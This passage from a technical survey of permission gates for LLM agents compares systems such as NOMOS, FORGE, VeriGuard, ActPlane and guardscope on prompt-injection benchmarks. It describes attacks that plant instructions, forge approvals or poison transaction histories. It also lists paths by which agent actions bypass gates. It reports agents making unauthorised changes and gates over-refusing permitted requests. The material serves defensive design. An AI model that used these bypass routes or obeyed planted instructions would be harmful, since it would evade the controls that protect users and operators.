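| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

Many of the violations without a gate were changes that the user hadn't confirmed. These rates apply if each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with NOMOS are 2.6% and 5.3%.

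The remaining errors mostly come from gaps in the compiled rules. All three airline violations concerned a baggage charge. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations fell under two clauses that NOMOS never compiled, and most of the others involved a tool that the confirmation rule should have covered but didn't. NOMOS also refused some permitted requests. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both.

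Compiling the rules seems to work about as well as writing them by hand. The agent completed 47.6% of airline runs with the compiled rules and 42.8% with 16 hand-written ones. The difference was statistically significant for single attempts but not for five successes in a row. A language model that reviewed each data-changing call produced similar task success to NOMOS, but runs took 74% longer on average. NOMOS's decisions take microseconds. The company behind NOMOS has published the rules but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

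### FORGE: compiling to Datalog

FORGE can also start from a policy document, which an ordinary language model translates into Datalog. Two checks then compare the translation with the original, one for requirements that no rule covers and the other for rules that the text doesn't justify. Further analysis can find contradictions and redundant rules. These steps don't guarantee a faithful translation, so Palumbo and colleagues treat policy validation as a separate task to finish before deployment.

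When the agent requests a call, FORGE gathers facts about the call, the user's identity and the events it depends on, then applies the rules. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the default set by the developer. The median decision took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests.

A simple leak test compared FORGE with a prompt that told the agent not to send out confidential data. With the prompt alone, GPT-4.1 mini leaked a top-secret document in all five trials. It leaked nothing in five trials under each of three FORGE configurations, and it still completed the harmless task every time.

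Another test used a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval to request data from US drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the same correct answers with FORGE, but trials took 67.3 seconds on average instead of 59.4 because agents had to obtain approval and try again.

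The costs were much higher on AgentDojo's tasks with planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, and then added different defences:

| Defence added | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model hides tools the task doesn't seem to need | 3.1% | 73.4% |
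| FORGE, rules about the origin of each action and its target | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FIDES's policy prohibits consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. It works like the two-state machine, with untrusted text as the trigger, and it also blocks legitimate tasks, because agents often have to read something before they can act on it. Rules about individual actions let more tasks through with about the same protection. FIDES can also hide tool results from the model, so this test of its policy inside FORGE may not reflect how well FIDES works.

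The few attacks that got through mostly concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this set-up. FORGE also can't check actions that bypass the parts of the program it monitors.

### VeriGuard: proving the policy code

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions that state what must be true before and after the function runs. VeriGuard prompts the user to resolve ambiguities, or chooses plausible answers if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the code until the code passes. Finally, a program verifier attempts to prove that the function meets the conditions, and any error it returns is used to revise the code again.

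The proof shows only that the code matches the conditions. If the model misunderstands the user's request when it writes the conditions, the verifier can prove that the code correctly implements the wrong policy. Miculicich and colleagues therefore expect a person to check the conditions. A language model also fills in the function's arguments during each run, so a correct function can still receive incorrect information.

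VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero on ASB, which Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. It also reduced the rate to zero for three other models. In a test that added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the first draft of the policy reduced the rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The rate seems to have reached zero before the proof stage. If so, the experiment doesn't show what the proof added.

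In two tests of access control, VeriGuard correctly classified every request to a hospital database and 95.1 to 97.2% of a web agent's actions. Most of its errors in the second test were refusals of permitted actions.

The most useful result for someone designing a harness concerns what happens after a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses on ASB with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
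|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the agent's action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call and return nothing | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

When VeriGuard blocked a call, explaining the refusal to the model raised task completion by almost 19 points. When VeriGuard only gave an explanation, without blocking the call, the model decided whether to proceed, and some attacks succeeded.

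### When a gate helps the agent finish

Security controls usually cost something in completed work, as ShellPlan and ActGov did. The τ²-bench results point the other way for airline tasks:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 29.6% | 42.0% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

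The rows use different models and rules, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Reddy and colleagues ran only eight retail tasks. The airline gain in the second row isn't statistically significant for a single attempt, but it is for two, three or four consecutive successes. Palumbo and colleagues averaged results across three models, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

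A forbidden change to an airline booking usually leaves the database wrong, which fails the run. If the gate blocks the change, the agent has another chance to find a correct solution. In retail, the tools themselves refuse many forbidden changes, so a second check adds little. It can even do harm, as when a bug in Reddy and colleagues' retail checks blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

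Some retail violations also don't affect the score. If an agent changes an order without asking the customer to confirm, the final database may still be right. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of runs that completed the task without breaking any of the rules they tracked. In retail, that share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with NOMOS, an improvement that a company counting only completed tasks would have missed. The gain almost disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

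The gain also depends on how many tasks are likely to lead the agent to break a rule. On eight airline tasks chosen for that reason, Reddy and colleagues' checks raised success by 30 points, compared with 12.4 points across all 50. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result for FORGE, a rise from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks, far more than on the full sets.

The cost is highest when the agent's job is to act on what it reads. Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo, with rules that mostly allowed the agent to act only on recipients, links or files that the user had named:

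| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid that person before. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise the article that Bob posted. The link is in Bob's message, not in the request, so the rule treats it like a link that an attacker planted. No adjustment to that rule can separate the two cases. The shop would have the same problem if it let the agent pay suppliers from their invoices, because the account number would appear only in a document that somebody else wrote.

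### What fixed attacks leave untested

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each set of tasks. They revised the banking policy, without consulting the attack runs, after its first version interfered with harmless tasks. However, some clauses in the other three policies name the kinds of target that the attacks use. A company would have to write its policy before it knew what attackers would try.

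AgentDojo's score can also count blocked attacks as successes and harmful attacks as failures. It judges an attack by whether the attacker's stated goal was met. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it scored 10.5% of the Slack attacks as successes although NOMOS had blocked every malicious call. Across eight runs of the office tasks, NOMOS allowed the agent to delete 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo scored those attacks as failures because the agent never sent the data the attacker wanted.

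The largest gap in these tests is that the attacks don't adapt to the gate. AgentDojo plants instructions prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the rules, learn from refusals and try again. Yu and colleagues wrote one attack with their own banking rules in mind. It added false claims that the account holder had approved the payment and that the recipient was already known. In 144 runs with NOMOS, no money reached the attacker's account.

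This is weak evidence about determined attackers. The gate's designers wrote the attack themselves, and without a gate it succeeded in 34.7% of runs, compared with 46.5% for the standard attack. NOMOS also stopped the standard attack in all 288 runs. If the 432 runs were independent samples of the attacks a bank would face, the true success rate would probably be below 0.7%, but that limit doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the rules and chooses the cases they handle worst.

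The adapted attack also got some payments past the rules. In seven of the 144 runs, the agent made a payment that the planted text had prompted, but sent it to someone in the account's history. NOMOS allowed these payments because it treats a payment to a known recipient as one the user requested. A rule to stop them would have to link each payment to a specific request from the user, and Yu and colleagues haven't tested such a rule.

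Attackers can also target the transaction history. NOMOS trusts the structured fields in tool results, so anyone who can get a record into the history can become a known recipient. AgentDojo's attacks can't test this because they only edit text in existing records. Yu and colleagues recommend treating any list of known recipients as something attackers will try to influence. A rule could recognize only people the user has paid before, ignore recent entries, or ask the user to confirm the first payment to anyone new.

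## The case for one gate, and which actions reach it

A limit on refunds protects the shop only if every refund passes through the code that applies the limit. The most direct way to ensure this is to send every tool call through one gate. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A rule protects only the calls that the system checks against it.
2. When every tool has its own checks, developers forget some of them and let others drift apart.
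3. A team can test, log and update one gate as a whole.
4. The gate must lie outside the model's reach.

The first premise is the idea behind complete mediation and is hard to dispute. The other three need evidence or qualification. Even if all four hold, it doesn't follow that every action an agent causes can reach a single gate.

### Checks scattered over many tools

Suppose the shop had written its limit of 200 into `issue_refund` itself. A developer later adds `issue_voucher`, copies the check on the amount and forgets the check on the recipient. When the shop lowers the limit to 150, somebody updates only one of the tools. Neither tool reports an error, so the shop may not notice until someone exploits the missing check or the old limit.

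The risk grows with the number of tools. If each tool's author independently has a 2% chance of leaving out a particular check, and the shop has 20 tools, the chance that at least one tool lacks it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, shows the problem on a larger scale. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. OpenClaw takes messages from 15 platforms, and the adapter for each platform has its own code for deciding which senders to trust. That part of the system accounts for 119 of the advisories, and a recurring root cause is that the code identifies senders by details that can change on the platform. Across all the advisories, Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw mostly decides trust separately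 at each layer and call site. Fixing one layer therefore does little against attacks that combine several.

These counts don't prove that one gate would have been safer. OpenClaw attracted unusual attention from security researchers, and the study doesn't compare it with a similar framework that has a single gate. A shared check could also have relied on the same changeable details, but the maintainers could then have corrected the mistake in one place instead of up to 15.

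### What one gate gains and risks

With one gate, the shop has a single decision function to test. A new limit takes effect for every tool at once, and the records of all decisions have the same format. Microsoft argues that mature systems already protect sensitive resources with central, deterministic checks instead of relying on each application to behave well.

One objection to a single gate is that it is a single point of failure, and OpenClaw provides evidence for that too. Its central gateway, which connects the other components, had 121 advisories, more than any other part. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity. The components rely on the gateway to establish that they can trust each other, so anyone who takes it over can reach everything it connects.

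Keeping a single gate small helps protect it. OpenClaw's gateway authenticates connections, tracks machines, queues commands, holds approval requests and routes messages. A permission gate only has to take a call and an identity and return a verdict. Leaving the other jobs elsewhere makes it easier to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to test a reference monitor completely. Later checks can also limit the damage if someone takes over the gate. For example, if the payment system also applies the clerk's own limit, the attacker still can't use the clerk's authority to issue a refund of 900.

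Scattered checks don't avoid the problem either. An attacker who wants to send money out of the shop needs only one payment tool with a weak check, so each separate check can add another place to fail.

A gate can also stop working. Under default deny, the agent then stops too, and the clerk has to issue refunds by hand until the gate is back. A company that can't accept such interruptions can run several copies of the gate with the same policy. Letting calls through while the gate is down would let anyone who can crash it bypass every rule.

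Delay is a weaker objection. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, checks agents' actions against a policy. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, evaluating a policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is the toolkit's full overhead when one agent runs in one process. When many agents communicate over a network, each checked interaction takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of cryptographic checks and network travel. Even that is short compared with a model's response time, so the delay becomes noticeable only when the gate has to wait for a person or a second model.

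### Keeping the gate outside the model's reach

An agent has no firm limits if it can edit the file containing its rules or if text from a tool can change them. In *Agenra*, the application checks the rules for a task against the signed-in user's request and then installs them where tool responses can't rewrite them.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses timing to draw the boundary. It enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and the network. A privileged process loads the enforcement code and the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't write to either. The agent can add rules for itself later, but these can't weaken the existing ones. If someone hijacks the agent, the worst it can do to the policy is omit its own additional rules.

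Even with a protected gate, the code around it and the reviewers still have to be trusted. The machine-checked proofs of *Agenra*'s core don't cover the ordinary Python code that passes calls to it. The core confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right to approve the call.

In guidance described by Help Net Security, Gee Rittenhouse and Eric Johnson call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, because it keeps working when the model misbehaves or its prompt contains hostile text. This holds only if the agent can't change the policy, so the shop should store it where none of the agent's tools can write.

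### What a request doesn't reveal

A gate examines a request before the effect occurs, so it can't check what a script does once it is running. The gate's log has a similar limitation. Microsoft's announcement of its toolkit says the log records execution outcomes, but the toolkit's limitations page says the log doesn't confirm whether an action succeeded in the outside world.

A gate may also lack information that only the data source has. In Microsoft's own example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document with a permitted search tool and summarises it in a permitted Slack message. The toolkit approves both calls because it has no record of who may read the document or where its contents may go. As with the shop's case files, the data source has to do the filtering. Under Rittenhouse and Johnson's test, an agent acting for a person shouldn't get any record that the person can't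 open through the normal application.

Both gaps are reasons to add checks beyond the gate, but the gate is still needed. A database can filter the case files by branch, but it has no information about the refund the agent will request next. Limits on files and network connections can contain a script, but they don't check whether a refund is correct.

### One policy at several points

A more realistic design therefore applies one policy at several points. Surapani and colleagues describe six places to put a check, from a filter next to the model to the service that owns the resource, and recommend combining them. In their design, a check near the model removes irrelevant tools, another validates the arguments, a gateway applies rules about resources, a sandbox limits effects on the machine, and the service confirms the final operation.

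Agentao divides permission handling among three parts, according to Jin and colleagues. The interface to the host application reports the current permissions and each decision, the part that runs tools checks calls and requests confirmation, and a lower layer limits shell commands and file access.

This differs from scattered checks because all the points take their rules from one policy and every call has to pass the main gate, whatever other checks it meets. A later point may refuse a call that the gate allowed, but it can't override a denial. This applies the strictest-verdict rule across several machines.

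The design brings back some of the risk of drift. A rule in the payment service can refer to a customer and an amount, but a rule in the kernel can refer only to things like programs, files and connections. Someone has to write the shop's policy in each set of terms, and the versions can diverge. A shared set of test calls, with the expected verdict at each point, would catch many of these differences before an agent runs.

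### Four places for a gate

The main choices differ in the information they have and the actions they can stop:

| Place | Information available | Main gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Tool, arguments, user and session | Actions that don't start with a tool call through the harness | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Gateway in front of tool servers | Tool, arguments and details sent with the request | Tools that the agent can reach without the gateway | Agent Governance Toolkit |
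| Cloud control plane | Similar to a gateway, for registered tool servers | Tool servers that nobody has registered | Microsoft Agent 365 |
| Operating-system kernel | Programs, files and connections | The user, the task and the purpose of the action | ActPlane |

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and why the call is happening.

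As a gateway, the Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an MCP client and the tool servers. It scans the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them, checks each call against rules that the developer writes in YAML or in the policy languages Cedar or Rego, and inspects the server's response. Microsoft (2026) published it under the permissive MIT licence, with integrations for several agent frameworks. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the integrations attach to the frameworks' own extension points, so a developer can also place the same policy engine inside the harness.

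Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit judges each call by itself, so it can't apply the rule against sending email after a confidential read. Microsoft also says the toolkit doesn't withdraw a credential when an agent moves on to another task. If the agent no longer needs the shop's email account but still holds the password, an attacker who later hijacks the agent gets the account too. Short-lived credentials from a separate service reduce that risk.

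A cloud control plane moves the gateway into a provider's service, where a company can manage many agents together. Microsoft's Agent 365, which is generally available, routes calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy when an agent makes them. The central view helps a company that has lost track of its agents, but if a developer connects an agent directly to another server, those calls bypass the gateway.

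### Enforcing rules in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues developed ActPlane to catch actions taken after a tool has started. A project might require the agent to run the tests before committing code (recording a change in the project's history). A gate in the harness can check a call that commits code directly, but it may miss a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane can stop the commit program whenever it starts, unless the test program has already finished successfully.

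To find out how many rules such a system could enforce, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects. The files contained 1,361 statements about what an agent should or shouldn't do:

| Evidence needed to apply the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| Several events, such as their order or where data came from | 16% |
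| The contents of a file | 38% |
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% |

ActPlane can enforce rules of the first two kinds, which make up 45% of the total. Many of these still need interpretation ("run the tests", for example, doesn't name a command), so ActPlane lets the agent read the project and write the concrete rule. That helps a cooperative agent remember its instructions, but only the rules loaded before the agent starts provide protection if someone hijacks it.

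On a test of rule-following built from those projects, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included prompt filters and text patterns on tool calls. The test concentrates on the kind of problem ActPlane was built to solve, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary work. In 361 personal-assistant tasks from another benchmark, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agents by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

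Part of that result comes from how ActPlane reports a refusal. An ordinary sandbox returns a short system error that doesn't identify the broken rule, so the agent has to guess what went wrong. ActPlane returns the rule that applied and what to do first.

A kernel check is hard to avoid but has little information about what an action means. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, treats such checks as a backstop. They can enforce fixed bans on files or network addresses but can't determine whether an action matches what the user wanted, so a vendor can't claim to meet the specification with kernel monitoring alone. In the shop, refunds of 45 and 450 might use the same program and the same encrypted connection, and the kernel couldn't tell them apart.

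### guardscope: 15 paths and eight designs

Vendors rarely describe clearly how much of an agent's activity a control covers. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked this out on paper and then tested part of the result.

They listed 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect and grouped them into nine families. A path counts as checked if it crosses a point where the control applies its policy. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter, and as bypassed if neither happens. For some paths, the answer depends on how the developer has connected the parts. This table condenses the analysis for three designs:

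| Family of paths | Paths | Checked by a plain gateway | Checked by harness permissions | Checked from the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside the harness's own process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Programs that the harness starts | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network connections other than tool calls | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls to remote tool servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to tool servers on the same machine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
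| Calls that one tool makes to another | 1 | Depends | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation to another agent | 1 | Depends | Depends | 1 |
| Jobs handed over for later execution | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends |
| Effects and messages outside tool calls | 3 | 0, and 1 depends | 0 | 3 |
| Total checked in every set-up | 15 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

A plain gateway checks only calls to remote tool servers, because nothing else has to pass through it. Harness permissions also cover local tool servers, tools that work entirely in the harness's memory, and programs that run as part of a tool call. A control in the kernel could check everything except tools that work only in the harness's memory and, depending on the set-up, jobs that another program runs later.

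The eight designs, including one with no control, add stricter gateways and combinations:

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A gateway for local tool servers too, with direct connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
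| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every design below the kernel. They are direct operations by the harness's own process, connections through a helper program on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, programs that keep running after a call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products by design, relying mostly on documentation, and found that most use the designs with narrower coverage. They placed Microsoft's cloud control planes in the same group as a plain gateway.

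The first of those five paths is questionable. The paper's example is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, but Claude Code checks calls to those tools against its path rules. Toyoda and colleagues seem to be counting the file operation the tool's code performs, not the call that led to it. If so, harness permissions protect ordinary file edits better than the total of five suggests, provided the tool does only what the call describes.

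The paper also concludes that combining designs below the kernel gives a control more information but no extra coverage. That is true for the five paths, since none of the designs checks any of them, but it is too strong as a general claim. According to the paper, a gateway can check a call from one tool to another if the developer routes the call through it, and harness permissions can't. Adding a gateway to harness permissions should therefore increase coverage in some set-ups, although the table shows no gain. Blocking direct network connections would close another path that harness permissions leave open.

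### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues prepared 15 test actions, which cover only four of the 15 paths: calls to remote tool servers, one kind of call to local tool servers, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, use credentials or open connections.

Each run has four steps:

1. guardscope starts the harness and the control, and confirms that the control refuses an action its policy forbids.
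2. It replays the prepared actions without a language model, so every run attempts the same things.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens.
4. guardscope compares the control's decision records with the sensor's record.

An action that takes effect without a matching decision counts as bypassed. A denial counts only if the sensor detects no trace of the action, so reporting a decision that had no effect can't improve the control's score.

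| Design tested | Tool calls (7) | Other actions (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit as a plain gateway | Only calls to remote servers checked | None checked |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | Only calls to remote servers checked | 2 prevented |
| Harness permissions | All checked | None checked |
| ActPlane in the kernel | None checked | 7 checked |

ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one, and the other eight bypassed it. In the analysis, a control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 paths, but a real control checks only the operations to which its developers have attached hooks. ActPlane's hooks covered none of the tool calls, and a documented gap also let one network action through.

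Harness permissions checked all seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together, these results suggest that a system with both would check 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination, but they recommend pairing checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel. ActPlane may take some work to install, since it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

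"Checked" means only that the action crossed an enforcement point. A gate with a bad policy could check all 15 actions and wrongly allow every one, so these figures don't show what share of attacks a gate would catch. ActPlane's single denial is little evidence of how well it stops attacks. The researchers also chose the actions, so seven out of 15 doesn't mean that ActPlane would check about half of what a real agent does.

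The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and don't prove that it is complete. In the tests, the plain gateway gave identical counts with two independently written harnesses, and most of the designs below the kernel gave identical counts on two types of processor.

### No tool runs except through the gate

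Telling an agent to use the gate doesn't help if it can also reach the tool directly, so the developer has to remove the other routes. The shop can keep the payment credential in a service that accepts requests only from the gate, so that a program that bypasses the gate can't make payments. The shop can also route tool servers on the agent's machine through the gate and block all network connections the job doesn't need.

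The shop can then use guardscope's method every night to compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the gate's log. A refund with no matching *allow* verdict shows that some route still avoids the gate. The comparison works because the provider's list doesn't depend on the agent or its harness. It also helps identify failed refunds, which the gate's log doesn't show because it records only attempts. An allowed refund that is missing from the provider's list probably failed.

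### Checking that the model made the call

A gate should also confirm that the model produced the tool call, because data from another source can have the same structure. After researchers reported flaws of this kind, AWS began rejecting tool calls supplied by the caller, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google and Vercel now match approvals or tool requests to ones already on record.

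The shop's harness could apply the same principle by saving the identifier, tool name and arguments of each call as soon as the model's reply arrives. The gate would accept a call only if it exactly matched a saved one, and would accept each saved call only once. An approval would have to be linked separately to the saved call. The saved calls must be stored where neither the agent nor the person sending it messages can change them.

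An origin check shows only that the model wrote the call. If the model follows a planted instruction to request a refund, the request comes from a genuine turn and passes the check, so the gate still needs all its other rules.

### An approval never switches off the sandbox

A person can approve a script without knowing what its code will do, so the sandbox has to stay on after approval. Otherwise, a single approval would remove the main limit on that code.

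When an approved job needs more access, the harness should add only the folder or network address it requires, and only for that run. The request for extra access should also go through the gate. The reviewer can then approve or refuse a specific change, such as permission to write to one more folder, instead of having to either block the job or run it without protection.

The harness should also set the sandbox's limits itself and confirm that they work. In the OpenClaw study, 39 advisories concerned the container meant to isolate the agent's tools. OpenClaw didn't enforce that isolation, which depended on how each user had configured the container software.

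Even a well-configured sandbox can't replace the gate. Surapani and colleagues call sandboxing necessary but incomplete, because it can stop a command from deleting the machine's files but can't determine whether the user's task called for sending an email. The shop needs the sandbox to contain a hostile file attachment and the gate to stop a refund to the wrong customer.

### Starting with a call that must fail

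An installed gate can still let every action through. Microsoft's toolkit does this if nobody loads a policy, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still describe the agent as governed. The toolkit denies calls when an error occurs during evaluation, but a missing policy isn't an error. Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which denies actions by default.

Before an agent starts work, its harness should therefore attempt a call that the policy forbids. guardscope won't begin a measurement until the control has refused such a call and recorded the refusal, because a program that has started isn't necessarily ready to enforce anything. The shop could register a harmless tool called `gate_test`, write a rule that denies it, and keep the agent off if the call runs.

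Each enforcement point needs its own test. If the harness refuses a test call, the call never reaches the gateway, so the shop has to send a separate one straight to the gateway. The shop can test the sandbox by trying to write an empty file outside the permitted folder. The harness test can also check default deny by calling a tool that no rule mentions. The shop should repeat these tests whenever it changes the policy, because an update that fails to load could leave a running agent with no rules.
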